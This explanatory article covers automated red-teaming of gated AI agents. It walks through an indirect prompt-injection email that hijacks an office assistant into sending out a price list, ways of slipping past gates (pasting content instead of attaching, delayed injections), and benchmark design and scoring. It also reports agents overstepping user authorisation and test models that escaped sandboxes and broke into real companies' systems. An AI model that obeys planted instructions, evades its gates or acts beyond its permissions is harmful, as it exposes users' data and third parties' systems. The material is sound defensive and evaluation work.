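# Automated red-teaming of gated AI agents: attack suites, blocked-attempt rates and regression testing

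## What is a gated agent, and what does an attack suite test?

An AI agent is a language model that works on a task by using software tools such as an email account, a web browser or a command line. A gated agent is an agent whose inputs or actions pass through checks outside the model, any of which can stop them. Automated red-teaming of a gated agent means using a program to run a prepared set of attacks against it, counting how many fail, and repeating the run after each change to the system. Developers do this because an agent with access to a company's mail and files can do real damage, and strangers can often get text to it by sending an email.

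### An office assistant and a bad email

For example, a company might give its staff an AI office assistant with three tools. One reads mail, one searches the company's files, and one sends messages, with or without attachments. A gate checks each message before the sending tool runs, and blocks it if it has an attachment and any recipient's address is outside the company.

The model can act on the mailbox only through the ordinary software around it. *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) describes the loop that agents of this kind run. The model receives the user's request and produces either a final answer or a tool call, a structured instruction that names a tool and fills in its arguments (for the sending tool, the recipients, text and attachments). The software executes the call and returns the result to the model as text. The model then produces its next call, and the loop continues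 until the model signals that the task is complete or reaches a limit on steps.

Suppose an employee asks the assistant to summarise the morning's mail and send the summary to her manager. A run that goes wrong looks like this:

1. The model calls the mail tool and gets back a dozen emails.
2. One of them comes from an outsider. Below some ordinary text about an invoice, it contains an instruction to the assistant: find the current price list and send it to an address outside the company.
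3. The model calls the file search, finds the price list, and calls the sending tool with the file attached and the outsider as recipient.
4. The model writes the summary and sends it to the manager.

If nothing stops step 3, the employee sees only a finished job. Shi and colleagues give a similar worked example, in which the user's inbox goes to an attacker's address while the task she asked for completes normally.

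The outsider's email is a prompt injection, an attack that places instructions where a language model will read them. In direct injection, the attacker is the person typing, such as an employee who tells the assistant to disregard the company's instructions and hand over salary records. In indirect injection, a third party plants the instructions in material the agent will fetch, such as an email or a web page. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, notes that the victim of indirect injection is often the user. Prompt injection can work because the developer's instructions, the user's request and the text of the emails all reach the model as a single input, and nothing in it reliably marks which parts carry authority. CAISI's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, a technical post from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, places this in a long line of computer-security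 failures in which a system does not keep trusted instructions apart from untrusted data.

What the outsider is really up against is the deployed configuration: the exact combination of model, system prompt (the developer's standing instructions, which precede every request), tools, permissions and gates that the staff use. Change one of these and a tester has a different system on his hands. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) contains a clean illustration. Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, commissioned a firm called Trajectory Labs to run 72 indirect-injection scenarios, ten times each, against several coding agents. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol carried out the attacker's goal in 19.03% of attempts when its coding agent, Codex, ran with full access, and in 5.83% when Codex ran with its automatic reviewer switched on. The model and the attacks were the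 same both times. (Anthropic competes with OpenAI and paid for the test, and its article notes that OpenAI had since released a new version of the reviewer.)

### Where the attack can fail

The outsider's email may first reach an input filter, which examines text before the model gets it. A filter can drop the email, remove the suspicious passage, or just flag it. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, flags suspicious content. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, a probe scans the files, web pages and other tool results that come back to the agent. If the content looks like a hijacking attempt, the probe adds a warning and passes the content along. The probe isn't strictly a gate, since it doesn't block anything, but it makes the model less likely to comply with the attempt.

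The next defence is the model's own training. Developers train models to disregard instructions that arrive inside data; NIST mentions training a model to follow a hierarchy of trust among the parts of its input. When this works, the assistant summarises the invoice email like any other and never makes the harmful call. Training can account for nearly all of a good result. In the Trajectory Labs test, an average of 0.09% of attacks succeeded against Anthropic's latest models with their permission checks switched off, so there were very few attacks left for the checks to stop. To measure the gate, a tester therefore has to count how many of the model's harmful attempts the gate stopped, rather than the share of attacks that failed for any reason.

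Few people in security would rely on training alone to secure a system. *SoK* (Dehghantanha, 2026), a survey of attacks on agents, recommends assuming that the model may follow any malicious instruction that reaches it. It also recommends treating the model as an untrusted code generator and validating its output before anything executes it.

If the injection works, the model calls the sending tool with the price list attached. The gate on the tool call finds a file and an outside address, and blocks the message. What happens next varies by product. By default, Progent, a research system built by Shi and colleagues, returns an error that explains the refusal and tells the model to continue the user's task. Claude Code does much the same, but after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session, it stops and asks the user. In either case, the employee still has a fair chance of getting her summary.

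A sandbox is an isolated environment that limits what any call can reach, without examining the calls themselves. A script that tries to upload the price list to a website fails because the machine has no route there. Anthropic describes sandboxing as safe but laborious, because each new capability needs configuring and anything that requires network access breaks the isolation. The office assistant has to send mail, so a sandbox that blocked outgoing mail would make the product useless.

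Last, the software can ask a person before it acts, but the evidence that this works is poor. Anthropic reports that Claude Code users approve 97% of its permission prompts. Most of those prompts concern harmless commands, but the company suspected that many people were approving them without reading, so it hired 1,053 testers. In each tester's coding session, the software replaced one permission prompt with a prompt for a plainly dangerous command. The testers refused it 13.6% of the time, while Claude Code's automatic check blocked 89% of the same commands. Refusals fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after fifty or more prompts. Anthropic had an interest in the comparison because it was about to make the automatic check its default. The testers also had none of their own code at risk, which may have made them more careless than an engineer on a live server would be. These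 caveats don't explain the decline over a session as easily, so a company that relies on human approval should probably ask for it rarely.

### Gates that apply rules and gates that are models

The office assistant's gate applies a fixed rule, written in advance, that depends on two facts about the message. Persuasive wording in the email does not affect the rule.

Progent extends the same idea to any tool. Its policy is a list of rules, each of which names a tool and states conditions on the arguments under which a call may or may not proceed. Rules that forbid take effect before rules that allow, and Progent blocks any call that matches no rule. On AgentDojo, a public benchmark of simulated agents that includes an office workspace with mail and files, Shi and colleagues report that attack success fell from 39.9% to 1.0%, with the agent still about as good at its legitimate tasks. (The model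 was GPT-4o, now an old one.)

Writing rules by hand for every request an employee might make is impractical, so Progent has a language model draft the policy from the user's request and propose changes during the run. An attacker might persuade that model to loosen the policy, so Shi and colleagues check each proposed change with a solver, a program that settles logical questions exactly. The solver determines whether the new policy would permit any call that the old one did not. Changes that only narrow the policy take effect at once, while those that widen it need approval. In their main test, the approver accepted every request for approval, to imitate a careless user, so the 1.0% does not depend on a vigilant human.

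Fixed rules have a weakness too, because they cover only what their author thought of. Shi and colleagues state that Progent cannot stop an attack that stays within the permissions the task needs, or one that targets the agent's text rather than its tool calls. In the office, an injection that gets the assistant to tell the manager that a fraudulent invoice is genuine involves no forbidden call. An injection that gets the model to paste the price list into the body of a message instead of attaching it also involves no forbidden call, and the message gets through every time because the gate checks for attachments.

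One can also write a blunter rule that gives up some useful features. OpenAI's *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* (2026) describes an optional setting that turns off or restricts the features through which data could leave a conversation. Browsing, for instance, uses stored copies of pages, so no live request leaves OpenAI's network. The Next Web's *OpenAI adds Lockdown Mode to ChatGPT to block data theft* points out that the setting does not stop injections from arriving. Users who turn it on lose live web access, agent mode and other features.

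Claude Code's auto mode is the best-documented example of the other kind of gate, in which the check is itself a language model. Fixed rules first allow read-only tools and edits inside the user's project folder. Everything else, including shell commands and web requests, goes to a classifier, a model that outputs only a decision to allow or block. The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic removes the agent's commentary so that the agent cannot persuade the classifier to allow an action, and removes tool results so that text in a hostile web page never reaches the classifier.

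The classifier works in two stages. The first makes a quick yes-or-no decision and is instructed to block uncertain cases. The second is slower and uses written-out reasoning to review whatever the first stage flagged. Anthropic published how each stage affects the error rates.

| | Harmless actions blocked (10,000 real tool calls) | Overreaching actions missed (52 real cases) | Data-theft attempts missed (1,000 synthetic cases) |
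|---|---|---|---|
| Quick stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

In the 52 real cases, which are only a small sample, the agent went beyond what its user had authorised, with no attacker involved. The data theft column is closer to the office assistant's situation. In both columns, the second stage prevents many needless refusals but lets through more of the dangerous actions.

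The classifier makes these errors, but it can also handle questions that a fixed rule can't. For example, a user might say "clean up the PR" (a pull request, a proposed change to shared code), which may or may not authorise overwriting the shared history. A rule can only forbid overwriting always or never, while the classifier can take the user's words into account. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier correctly identified the danger but misjudged whether the user had consented to it.

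Products tend to combine the two kinds. According to Anthropic's configuration guide, Claude Code checks its rules for denying an action or prompting the user before it runs the classifier. Google says Chrome's browsing agent also combines limits on which sites it can interact with, a separate model that vets its actions, and user confirmation for critical steps.

### Why only the rule always gives the same answer

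The office assistant's rule compares an address with the company's domain, and it gives the same result for the same message on every run and every machine. A language model can give different answers to the same input. At each step, it computes a score for every token (a word or piece of a word) in its vocabulary and converts the scores into probabilities. A component called the decoder then picks one token, usually at random in proportion to the probabilities. An operator can remove this randomness by setting a parameter called temperature to zero, which makes the decoder always pick the token with the highest score.

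Even so, hosted models vary. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, from the AI company Thinking Machines, traces the cause to rounding. Computers round as they add, so the order in which they add a long list of numbers affects the last digits of the sum. A server processes requests from many users in batches, and the batch size affects the order of the additions, so the same question can get slightly different scores depending on how busy the server is. When two tokens have nearly equal scores, that is enough to change which one scores higher, and everything after that token may change. Thinking Machines sent an openly available model the same request about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the 103rd, 992 continued with "Queens, New York" as Feynman's birthplace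 and 8 with "New York City".

Other models vary more or less than this. *Quantifying non deterministic drift in large language models* (2026) found that, at temperature zero, GPT-4o mini produced different outputs roughly a quarter of the time and Llama 3.1 8B less than a tenth. If a gate answers with a single yes or no, its answer should change between runs only when the scores for "yes" and "no" nearly tie. An attacker would presumably look for those cases.

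Variation caused by rounding can be removed. When Thinking Machines used arithmetic routines whose order of addition does not depend on the batch, all 1,000 answers came out identical. In a separate test on a smaller model, the change slowed a job from 26 seconds to 42. But these routines produce the same answer only when the input is identical. Shi and colleagues note that small changes of wording, with no change of meaning, can lead a model to a different decision, and attackers can reword their requests. A company that rents its model also does not control when the model changes. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) warns that cloud providers may put a new version behind an old name without announcing it.

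A fixed rule does not make the agent behind it repeatable, though. The model may act on the outsider's email in one run and not in the next, so the gate may have a harmful call to block in only some runs. *The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026) lists other sources of variation: the documents the agent retrieves, the tools available at that moment, timeouts and retries, and live databases and web pages. Fixing the random seed, the number that starts off the decoder's draws, controls none of these. In Progent, the policy can also vary because a model drafts it, so two runs of the same request may end up under different policies, even though each policy then applies without variation.

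### How a closed hole reopens

Red-teaming means attacking a system on its owner's behalf to find its weaknesses before an adversary does. In regression testing, an older software practice, developers rerun the tests a program used to pass after each change. A new failure, called a regression, means that the change broke something. With continuous integration (CI), a server runs these tests whenever a developer submits a change, and a failure can block the change from release. An attack suite draws on both red-teaming and regression testing. It is a versioned collection of attacks, and of situations to run them in, that a program can launch against the agent repeatedly. Regression testing carries over imperfectly because it assumes that the same input gives the same output. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) lists regression suites among the practices that batching undermines.

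Ordinary programs regress because their parts depend on one another in ways that somebody forgot. Agents can regress for the same reason, but they are also harder to check, because a model's resistance to a given attack isn't written in any file developers can inspect. Nobody can tell just by reading an edit whether the model still resists the attack.

Consider what might happen to the office assistant over a few months. Staff complain that it ignores the to-do items in their mail, and a developer adds a line to the system prompt telling it to act on them. The outsider's email now reads a good deal like a to-do item. Then the company moves to a newer model, which happens to paste documents into messages where the old one attached them, and the price list goes out past a gate that nobody has touched. Then someone adds a tool that shares files by link. The gate examines only calls to the sending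 tool, so it never runs. (Progent's default of blocking whatever no rule mentions would catch this last one. A gate that lists only forbidden things would not.)

Edits to rules can do it too, and there are real cases. Permission rules in Claude Code run before the classifier, so a rule allowing any Python command in effect allows anything a Python program can do, without the classifier checking it. Anthropic found that by June 2026 almost half of active command-line users had written some rule allowing shell commands, and that most of those rules were about as broad as the Python example. Auto mode now suspends such rules while it is on.

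A change that improves a classifier overall can still make it miss some attacks it used to catch. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, spent two weeks inserting synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions and gave Anthropic a set of those that got past the classifier. Anthropic strengthened the classifier, mainly by giving it more information about the environment it protects. Apollo then tested it again with attacks that Anthropic had never had access to. The new version caught about half of the attacks that the old one had missed, and missed about 2% of the attacks that the old one had caught. Across all the attacks, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%, so the change was clearly worth making, but the overall figure alone would not have revealed the new misses.

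### Two purposes, two kinds of test

People run attack suites to find unknown vulnerabilities and to make sure that known ones stay fixed. A single suite does not do both well, because the two purposes call for conflicting designs.

A check for known weaknesses must use the same attacks, situations and test of success each time. Otherwise, a change in the score could come from the suite rather than the agent. The attacks can be old and widely known, because the company is checking whether the agent still keeps the price list confidential after Thursday's edit to the system prompt.

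A search for new vulnerabilities needs attacks that nobody has yet tried on this configuration, ideally ones that the attacker revises after seeing how the system responds. CAISI tested an agent built on the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet in AgentDojo's office workspace, where the strongest existing attack succeeded 11% of the time. Together with red-teamers from the UK AI Security Institute, it then developed new attacks for that model, using one portion of the user tasks for development and held-out tasks for measurement. The strongest new attack succeeded 81% of the time. The model is long out of date, and neither number describes a current one. Still, the agent was the same in both measurements, so a developer who had run only the existing attacks would have underestimated how vulnerable it was to new ones.

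None of Trajectory Labs' 720 attempts succeeded against Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5 in auto mode. Trajectory Labs had optimised the attacks against an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.7, and nobody had adapted them to the newer models. The result is an excellent baseline for regression testing, since any later success would suggest that the defences had weakened. It doesn't show how well Opus 5 would resist an attacker who had spent a week working on that model, and NIST cautions in general that evaluations may underestimate what attackers with more time, resources or luck can find.

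When a regression test finds no problems, the developer knows only that those particular attacks did not get through on that configuration during that run. If a search for new attacks finds none, the developer can't tell from the result whether there was little to find or the searchers were not good enough. A successful search is more useful, because the attack it found can be added to the regression suite once the vulnerability is fixed.

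## How is an attack suite built and run?

The common design for an attack suite goes back to *AgentDojo*, which Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues published in 2024. The design has a simulated workplace, a list of ordinary jobs for the agent, a list of things an attacker might want, and a program that combines them and checks what happened.

### Four workplaces and 629 cases

AgentDojo simulates four environments: an office with email, calendar and file storage; a company's Slack channels; a travel agency; and a bank account. Each environment is a set of data objects in a program's memory, filled with invented content. The tools are short functions that read or change these objects. When the agent sends an email, the function adds an entry to the simulated mailbox, and no email leaves the machine.

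For each workplace, Debenedetti and colleagues wrote user tasks, which are ordinary requests such as paying a bill, and injection tasks, which are attackers' goals such as getting the user's security code. The program then pairs every user task with every injection task in the same workplace.

| Workplace | Tools | User tasks | Injection tasks | Pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Office | 24 | 40 | 6 | 240 |
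| Slack | 11 | 21 | 5 | 105 |
| Travel | 28 | 20 | 7 | 140 |
| Banking | 11 | 16 | 9 | 144 |
| Total | 74 | 97 | 27 | 629 |

Pairing produces many cases with little work, since each new attacker goal in the office adds forty. But the 240 office cases test only six goals, so the suite is less varied than its size suggests.

The workplace data contains placeholders where an outsider could plausibly write, such as the body of an email. An attack is a function that takes the attacker's goal and returns text for these placeholders, so a tester can try new wording on all 629 pairs without editing any of them. Each user task comes with the sequence of tool calls that solves it. The attack can use this sequence to pick placeholders in the output of those calls, where the agent is likely to read them.

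Each injection task has a short function that inspects the workplace before and after the run to check whether the attack worked. It might look for a new email to the attacker's address containing the security code. A similar function checks the user's task. Debenedetti and colleagues chose not to use a language model as the judge, because an injection good enough to hijack the agent might also hijack the judge.

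AgentDojo treats an agent as a chain of components, so a tester can easily insert a gate, such as a detector between the tools and the model, and run the same cases with and without it. In 2024, a full run on GPT-4o cost about $35, plus $4 for the 97 user tasks without an attack.

An agent may be unable to achieve some of the attacker's goals even without defences. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) describes how AgentDojo checks for this by also giving the agent those goals as plain user requests. If the agent can't achieve a goal when its own user asks, a failed attack with that goal provides no evidence about the defences. Difficulty also matters for achievable goals. One travel goal requires the agent to book the most expensive hotel in Paris and email the user's personal details to the attacker. GPT-4o often did one of the two but never both,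 so the attack scored 0%.

The suite is still in use. *The Surface You Test Is Not the Surface That Breaks* (2026) ran all four workplaces on 13 models from six providers.

### What later suites added

AgentDojo had no command line, so it couldn't test the worst attack on a coding agent, which is getting it to download a program from an untrusted address and run it. CAISI added this attack, along with a Linux machine running in a container (a packaged environment partly isolated from its host). It also wrote office goals in which the agent sends out all of the user's cloud files, or emails a phishing link to everyone the user is due to meet. Its staff spent several days on the work, including fixing bugs in the original scenarios. They also removed some low-quality tasks, according to *AgentDojo-Inspect*, the official record of this version, published under CAISI's earlier name, the U.S.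 AI Safety Institute. The ETH Zurich team has since added most of the fixes and the file-theft goals to the original AgentDojo, which now has over 900 pairs.

For agents that use a browser, there is WASP, a 2025 benchmark that plants its injections in web pages.

*AgentRedBench* (Dingeto and Leeney, 2026) has the widest coverage of business software, with 24 services, including Gmail, Salesforce and Jira. The services are imitations, but their tools have the same definitions as the real ones. The attacks exploit user requests that leave something unspecified, which is subtler than telling the agent to ignore previous instructions. For example, a user asks the agent to reply to urgent mail without saying to whom, and a planted email supplies an address. In 50 more scenarios, each spanning two services, text planted in one service is meant to lead the agent to change something in the other.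 With no gate in place, 34 of these worked against Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model.

In AgentRedBench, a language model writes a new attack text for each run and can revise it up to four times after reading why the last one failed. This suits a search for weaknesses better than a regression test. To measure a gate, Dingeto and Leeney instead saved attacks that had worked and replayed them with the gate off and on. Against Haiku, the attacks' success rate fell from 87.1% to 11.0% over 163 scenarios. They had trained the gate, a classifier, on attacks from their own benchmark, and the saved attacks could not adapt to it, so a determined attacker would probably succeed more than 11% of the time.

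### One run, from reset to clean-up

The company with the office assistant could turn the invoice email into a scenario in which the legitimate task is to summarize the mail and the attacker's goal is to steal the price list.

1. **Reset the environment.** The test program loads a fresh copy of the invented mailbox and files. If a stolen price list from the previous run were still in the outbox, this run would score as a successful attack. Runs that go on at the same time need separate copies. Dingeto and Leeney ran into interference between parallel runs while writing their scenarios.

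2. **Load the deployed configuration.** The program starts the assistant with the model, system prompt, tools, permissions and gate that the staff use, and logs the version of each. Without the log, nobody could later work out which change had lowered the score.

3. **Plant the attack.** The program puts the attack text into the invoice email and confirms that it is there. In an early run of AgentRedBench, 75 attacks on Google's Gemini 3 Flash models failed before they reached the target, because a length limit had cut off the attacking model's output. Dingeto and Leeney raised the limit and ran those scenarios again.

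4. **Run the task.** The program sends the employee's request and lets the assistant work until it finishes or reaches a limit on steps or time.

5. **Record every tool call and gate decision.** The log needs each call as the model made it, the gate's decision, and what the software then executed. It should also show whether the assistant opened the hostile email at all. In a pilot for AgentRedBench, 15 scenarios went to a second or third attempt, and in 13% of those the agent had never read the attack.

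6. **Score the run.** The dummy price list contains a random string that appears nowhere else. If the string turns up in any message to an outside address, the attack succeeded, whether the assistant attached the file or pasted its contents. (A check that looked only at attachments would have the same blind spot as the gate.) AgentRedBench likewise gives each scenario in its final panel a specific token, link or address to look for. The program also checks that the manager got her summary.

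7. **Clean up.** The program saves the log, deletes the environment and cancels any credentials it issued.

A broken suite can look like an excellent defence, because if the sending tool fails every time, the price list never leaves and the blocked rate is 100%. Dingeto and Leeney therefore begin every experiment with two smoke tests, quick checks that the whole process works, from loading a scenario to the judge's verdict. In each test the user makes a harmless request to send a message, through Gmail in one and Slack in the other. AgentRedBench also checks each scenario file for missing fields when loading it and stops with an error if it finds any, so a faulty file can't drop out of the count unnoticed.

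### What has to match the product

AgentDojo used a short, generic system prompt for its main comparison of models, with additions for a few of them. If a company tested its own assistant with a generic prompt, it would leave out the line telling the assistant to act on to-do items in emails, and the test would miss the weakness that line created.

The list of tools matters at least as much. Tool definitions take up space in the model's input and cost money, but a tester who supplies only the tools the task needs is testing a safer agent than the one the staff use, because most attacks need a tool that the user's job doesn't. When Debenedetti and colleagues limited GPT-4o to tools it had chosen before reading any untrusted data, attack success fell from around half to 7.5%. In 17% of the cases, the tools needed for the user's job were enough to carry out the attack.

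Sometimes the tool list has to be trimmed. OpenAI's interface rejects requests with more than 128 tool definitions, and the Salesforce connector in AgentRedBench has 740, so Dingeto and Leeney picked a subset for each scenario. A product built on the same interface would face the same limit, so a company should test with the same tools its product would send.

The test account's permissions can make an agent look more or less secure than it is. If the account can open every file in the company, attacks will reach documents that an ordinary employee's assistant couldn't. If it can't open the price list, every attack will fail whether or not the gate works. Users' own settings also matter, since a test on default settings would have missed the broad rules that many Claude Code users had written.

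The test has to use the same version of the gate as the product, with the same rules and, if the gate is a classifier, the same model. It also has to handle blocks the same way. Progent and Claude Code normally let the model continue after a block, whereas the detector that Debenedetti and colleagues tested ends the run as soon as it finds anything. If the test program stops at the first block and the product doesn't, the tester won't see the model's second try, which may go through a tool that the gate doesn't cover.

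Even the attack text can become outdated when the product changes. AgentDojo's standard attack addresses the model and the user by name. On GPT-4o it succeeded 47.7% of the time with the right names, 23.7% when it named the wrong model, and 23.2% when it named the wrong user. So if a company switches to another maker's model and forgets to update the name in its attacks, the attack success rate could halve even though its defences haven't improved.

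### What the tester can simulate

To avoid attacking the company's real mailbox, testers can use an imitation, which is mostly adequate if its tools take the same inputs and return results in the same form. Gaps in the imitation do affect the score, though. In an earlier version of AgentRedBench, twelve scenarios mentioned a channel or task that didn't exist in the imitation service. Some models reported that it was missing and others made up a substitute, so the results partly reflected how each model handles missing items. Correcting the scenarios changed the scores by no more than three points.

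Side effects are easier to overlook when imitating a service. A real chat service may fetch a preview of any link in a message, and the fetch can send data to the attacker before anyone clicks. Dingeto and Leeney include this pattern among their two-service scenarios. The theft would not occur in an imitation that only stores messages.

Some test systems save effort by having a language model simulate the tools. Debenedetti and colleagues argue against this for injection tests, because the attack might also work on the simulator.

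Invented data is also usually sparse. All of AgentDojo's workplaces together hold 136 kilobytes, less than many email attachments. Attacks on GPT-4o succeeded 92% of the time in the Slack workplace, and Debenedetti and colleagues suspect this is because the attacker controls so much of what the tools return there. They also found injections worked best near the end of a tool's output. An assistant that reads three emails, the last one hostile, is probably easier to hijack than one that reads forty with the hostile one in the middle. A tester should use a mailbox of realistic size and vary where the attack appears.

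If the product asks a person for approval, a script can answer in that person's place. A script that always approves, like the approver in the Progent test, tests the worst case. A script that always refuses makes human approval look far more effective than Anthropic found it to be.

A long working day may be the hardest thing to simulate. AgentDojo starts a new conversation for every task, while a real assistant might keep one going from morning to evening. Debenedetti and colleagues point out that an injection could tell the agent to wait until the user asks for something that requires the tools the attack needs. A suite of single tasks can't catch this kind of delayed attack.

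### How the choice of scenarios sets the rate

The choice of scenarios in a suite can change the attack success rate more than many defences do. AgentRedBench is a useful example because Dingeto and Leeney published the numbers at each stage.

The suite began as 1,731 raw scenarios, some written by hand and the rest generated by a language model. A first filter kept the 648 in which an attack on Claude Haiku 4.5 had at least partly succeeded while the scenarios were being written. A cap of five scenarios for each combination of service and attack type reduced these to 258. The test had a limit of three hours per model and ran out of time after 215 scenarios.

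On those 215 scenarios, with no gate and up to five attempts at each, the attack success rate, counting partial successes, ranged from 32% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 81% for Gemini 3 Flash. Dingeto and Leeney call these rates an upper bound on what a random sample of scenarios would show, and base their argument on how the models rank instead.

The filter probably made a large difference. Haiku's rate on the final panel was 79.5%, but only 37% of the raw scenarios ever produced even a partial success against it. The two figures aren't strictly comparable because some raw scenarios were broken and the number of attempts may have differed.

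Whether the filter was fair depends on why the other 1,083 scenarios failed. Some could never have worked, because they called for tools that didn't exist or clashed with data already in the imitation services. Leaving those out is right, since they would count as blocked however weak the defences were. But in others Haiku presumably resisted a workable attack, and leaving those out removes the model's successes from its score. Dingeto and Leeney don't say how many scenarios were of each kind, so readers can't work out what the rate would have been across all the workable ones.

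"Upper bound" is also a safer description for Haiku than for the other seven models, because the panel leaves out scenarios that Haiku resisted but that might have fooled another model, such as Gemini. The ranking of the models isn't entirely reliable either, since a panel made up of Haiku's failures will tend to raise Haiku's rate more than any other model's. Dingeto and Leeney attribute the 47-point gap between Haiku and Sonnet to differences in safety training, but some of it probably comes from the filter.

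Authors can just as easily lower the attack success rate through their choice of scenarios. Two of AgentRedBench's attack types almost never worked on any model, because the user's request explicitly ruled out the harmful action ("update only the description"). Dingeto and Leeney deliberately included few scenarios of these types. If such scenarios had made up half of the panel, every model's attack success rate would have been roughly halved.

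A filter like this one makes sense for regression testing, because a scenario in which the attack has worked before is a sensitive test of whether it works again, while one in which it has never worked on any system mostly adds to the cost of running the suite. But the company shouldn't quote the resulting rate as the chance that an attack on its assistant will succeed.

### Keeping the test away from real systems

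An attack suite tries to make an agent do harm, and the harm may be real if the agent can reach real systems during a test. In 2026, several AI companies found that this had happened in their own tests. Those tests measured how well models can hack, which is more dangerous to test than whether an office assistant can be tricked, but the failures in the test environments would matter for any agent with a network connection.

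The fullest account is Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs and found that in six of them Claude models had broken into real systems, which belonged to a total of three organisations. The test prompt told the models they were in a simulation with no internet access, but the connection was open because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the outside firm that ran the environment. The models mostly took the real systems for part of the exercise. In one case, a model published a malicious software package that ran on 15 real machines. The earliest incidents happened in April, but Anthropic didn't discover them until late July. The two organisations it had managed to contact hadn't noticed anything.

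Irregular also ran tests for other companies. According to The Star's *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026), Meta said that a misconfiguration by Irregular gave one of Meta's models internet access, and that the model then exploited a flaw in another company's service. Reuters' *Gemini hacked 3 companies in first known autonomous breakout by Google's AI* (2026) describes a May test in which Google's model got into three real companies' systems. Irregular told Reuters that the cause was the same as in the other cases and that it had since fixed all known issues.

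The network itself has to refuse outgoing connections from the test environment, because a sentence in the prompt doesn't isolate anything. Such a sentence would also make the tested configuration differ from the real one, since the staff's assistant doesn't have it. Somebody also has to check that the network refuses connections. A test program can do this at the start of every batch by trying to reach the internet from inside the environment and stopping if it gets through. Anthropic lists a check of every internet path and live monitoring of the logs among the measures that could have prevented its incidents or made them less likely.

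Some suites need more checking than others. AgentDojo's original tools only edit objects in memory, so a hijacked agent can't use them to reach other systems. If a suite includes a command line, as CAISI's version does, the agent can reach whatever the machine running it can reach, and by default a container can usually reach the internet.

Fortune (2026) discusses Meta's case alongside an earlier one, in which OpenAI's models escaped from a secure test environment through a previously unknown software flaw and breached the AI platform Hugging Face. Checking for open connections would not have been enough to prevent that escape. Anthropic concludes that test environments increasingly need the same standard of security as any other system its models run in. It also plans to check its vendors more closely, because in its own case it and the vendor each wrongly assumed that they understood each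 other.

The credentials in a test should be dummies that work only there. If someone copies a live key into the test, a hijacked agent may be able to use it on the real mailbox. Invented names should also be chosen carefully. The fictional target in one of the Google breaches had the same name as a real company, according to Hindustan Times' *Gemini hacked 3 AI companies during testing by cybersecurity firm*, and one of Anthropic's incidents began in the same way. Web and email addresses in a test can avoid this problem by ending in ".test" or ".example", which internet standards reserve so that nobody can register an address that uses them.

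Isolation can distort the score too. If the hijacked assistant tries to upload the price list and fails only because the test network has no outside connection, the run looks like a blocked attack, although the upload would have succeeded in production. One remedy is a decoy server inside the test network that answers at the attacker's address and stores whatever it receives. The success test can then search both the outbox and the decoy for the random string.

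## What counts as a blocked attempt?

If the price list is still inside the company at the end of a run, the attack failed, but that doesn't show that the gate works, because the assistant may have crashed before it opened the mail. Before it calculates any rate, the test program therefore has to use the log to sort every attempt by what happened.

### Five outcomes

| Outcome | What it looks like with the invoice email |
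|---|---|
| Undelivered | The attack text never reached the model, for instance because the assistant didn't open the email |
| Resisted | The model read the attack and made no harmful call |
| Stopped | The model called the sending tool with the price list, and the gate blocked the call |
| Carried out | The price list went to the outside address |
| Broken | The mail tool crashed, or the run hit its time limit halfway |

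Attempts are harder to classify when the model never sees the attack. If an input filter removed the attack from the email, the attempt counts as blocked because a defence stopped it. It doesn't count as blocked if the assistant simply never opened the email, since no defence acted. The unopened email was harmless in that run, but the attacker can send another with a better subject line, and the run doesn't show what the assistant would do after reading it.

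One attempt can also contain several harmful calls. After the gate blocks the attachment, the model may paste the price list into the body of a second message, which gets through. That attempt counts as carried out, because the attacker has the price list. A run that crashes after the message is sent also counts as carried out.

### The two rates

The tester counts every attempt as valid except broken runs and attacks that weren't delivered for reasons unrelated to any defence.

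End-to-end blocked rate = 1 − (attempts carried out ÷ valid attempts)

Gate catch rate = harmful actions the gate stopped ÷ harmful actions the model tried

The first rate is calculated over whole attempts, so the attempt in which the attachment was blocked but the price list was pasted counts as a failure. The second is calculated over individual actions, so the same attempt counts as one blocked action out of two.

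Counting undelivered attacks and broken runs as blocked inflates the end-to-end blocked rate. Suppose a company makes 1,000 attempts, of which 200 are undelivered or broken and 40 succeed. The attack success rate is 40 in 800, or 5%, but counting every attempt without a theft as blocked would lower it to 4%. If an update then made the mail tool crash in half of all runs, the reported success rate would fall by about half, and the update would look like a security improvement.

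Published figures aren't always clear about what counts as a blocked attempt. In AgentRedBench, the attacking model failed to produce a usable attack in 14 of the 215 scenarios for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Dingeto and Leeney write in one place that they excluded such failures and in another that they counted them as failed attacks. Sonnet's published attack success rate of 32.1% fits only the second description, since it equals 69 successes in 215 scenarios. Excluding the 14 scenarios would raise it to 34.3%.

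Undelivered attacks don't distort the gate catch rate, because the model attempted no action for the gate to block, although they leave fewer actions to calculate it from. Broken runs can inflate the rate. If the model calls the sending tool and the tool times out, the price list isn't sent, and a program that checks only the outbox may count this as a block by the gate. The program should count a block only when the log shows that the gate decided to block the action.

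A fault in the gate itself needs different treatment. If a check times out or returns an answer that the software can't read, some products let the call proceed. The attempt then counts as carried out, because the same thing would happen with a real user's assistant. In *Why LLM Agents Collapse Without Oversight* (2026), for example, the defence relied on the model to review its own plan and produce a safety flag for the software to act on. On attacks drawn from AgentDojo, this cut attack success from 47.3% to 2.5% for GPT-5.5 and Claude Haiku combined, but only from 76.8% to 47.3% for Grok 4. In the logs, Grok 4 rarely produced a flag that the software could parse on banking and travel tasks. The paper reasonably sets Grok 4 aside as an anomaly when arguing that its attacks also work on AgentDojo, but a company running Grok 4 behind this defence would still have faced the 47.3% attack success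 rate.

### A broken gate behind a steady score

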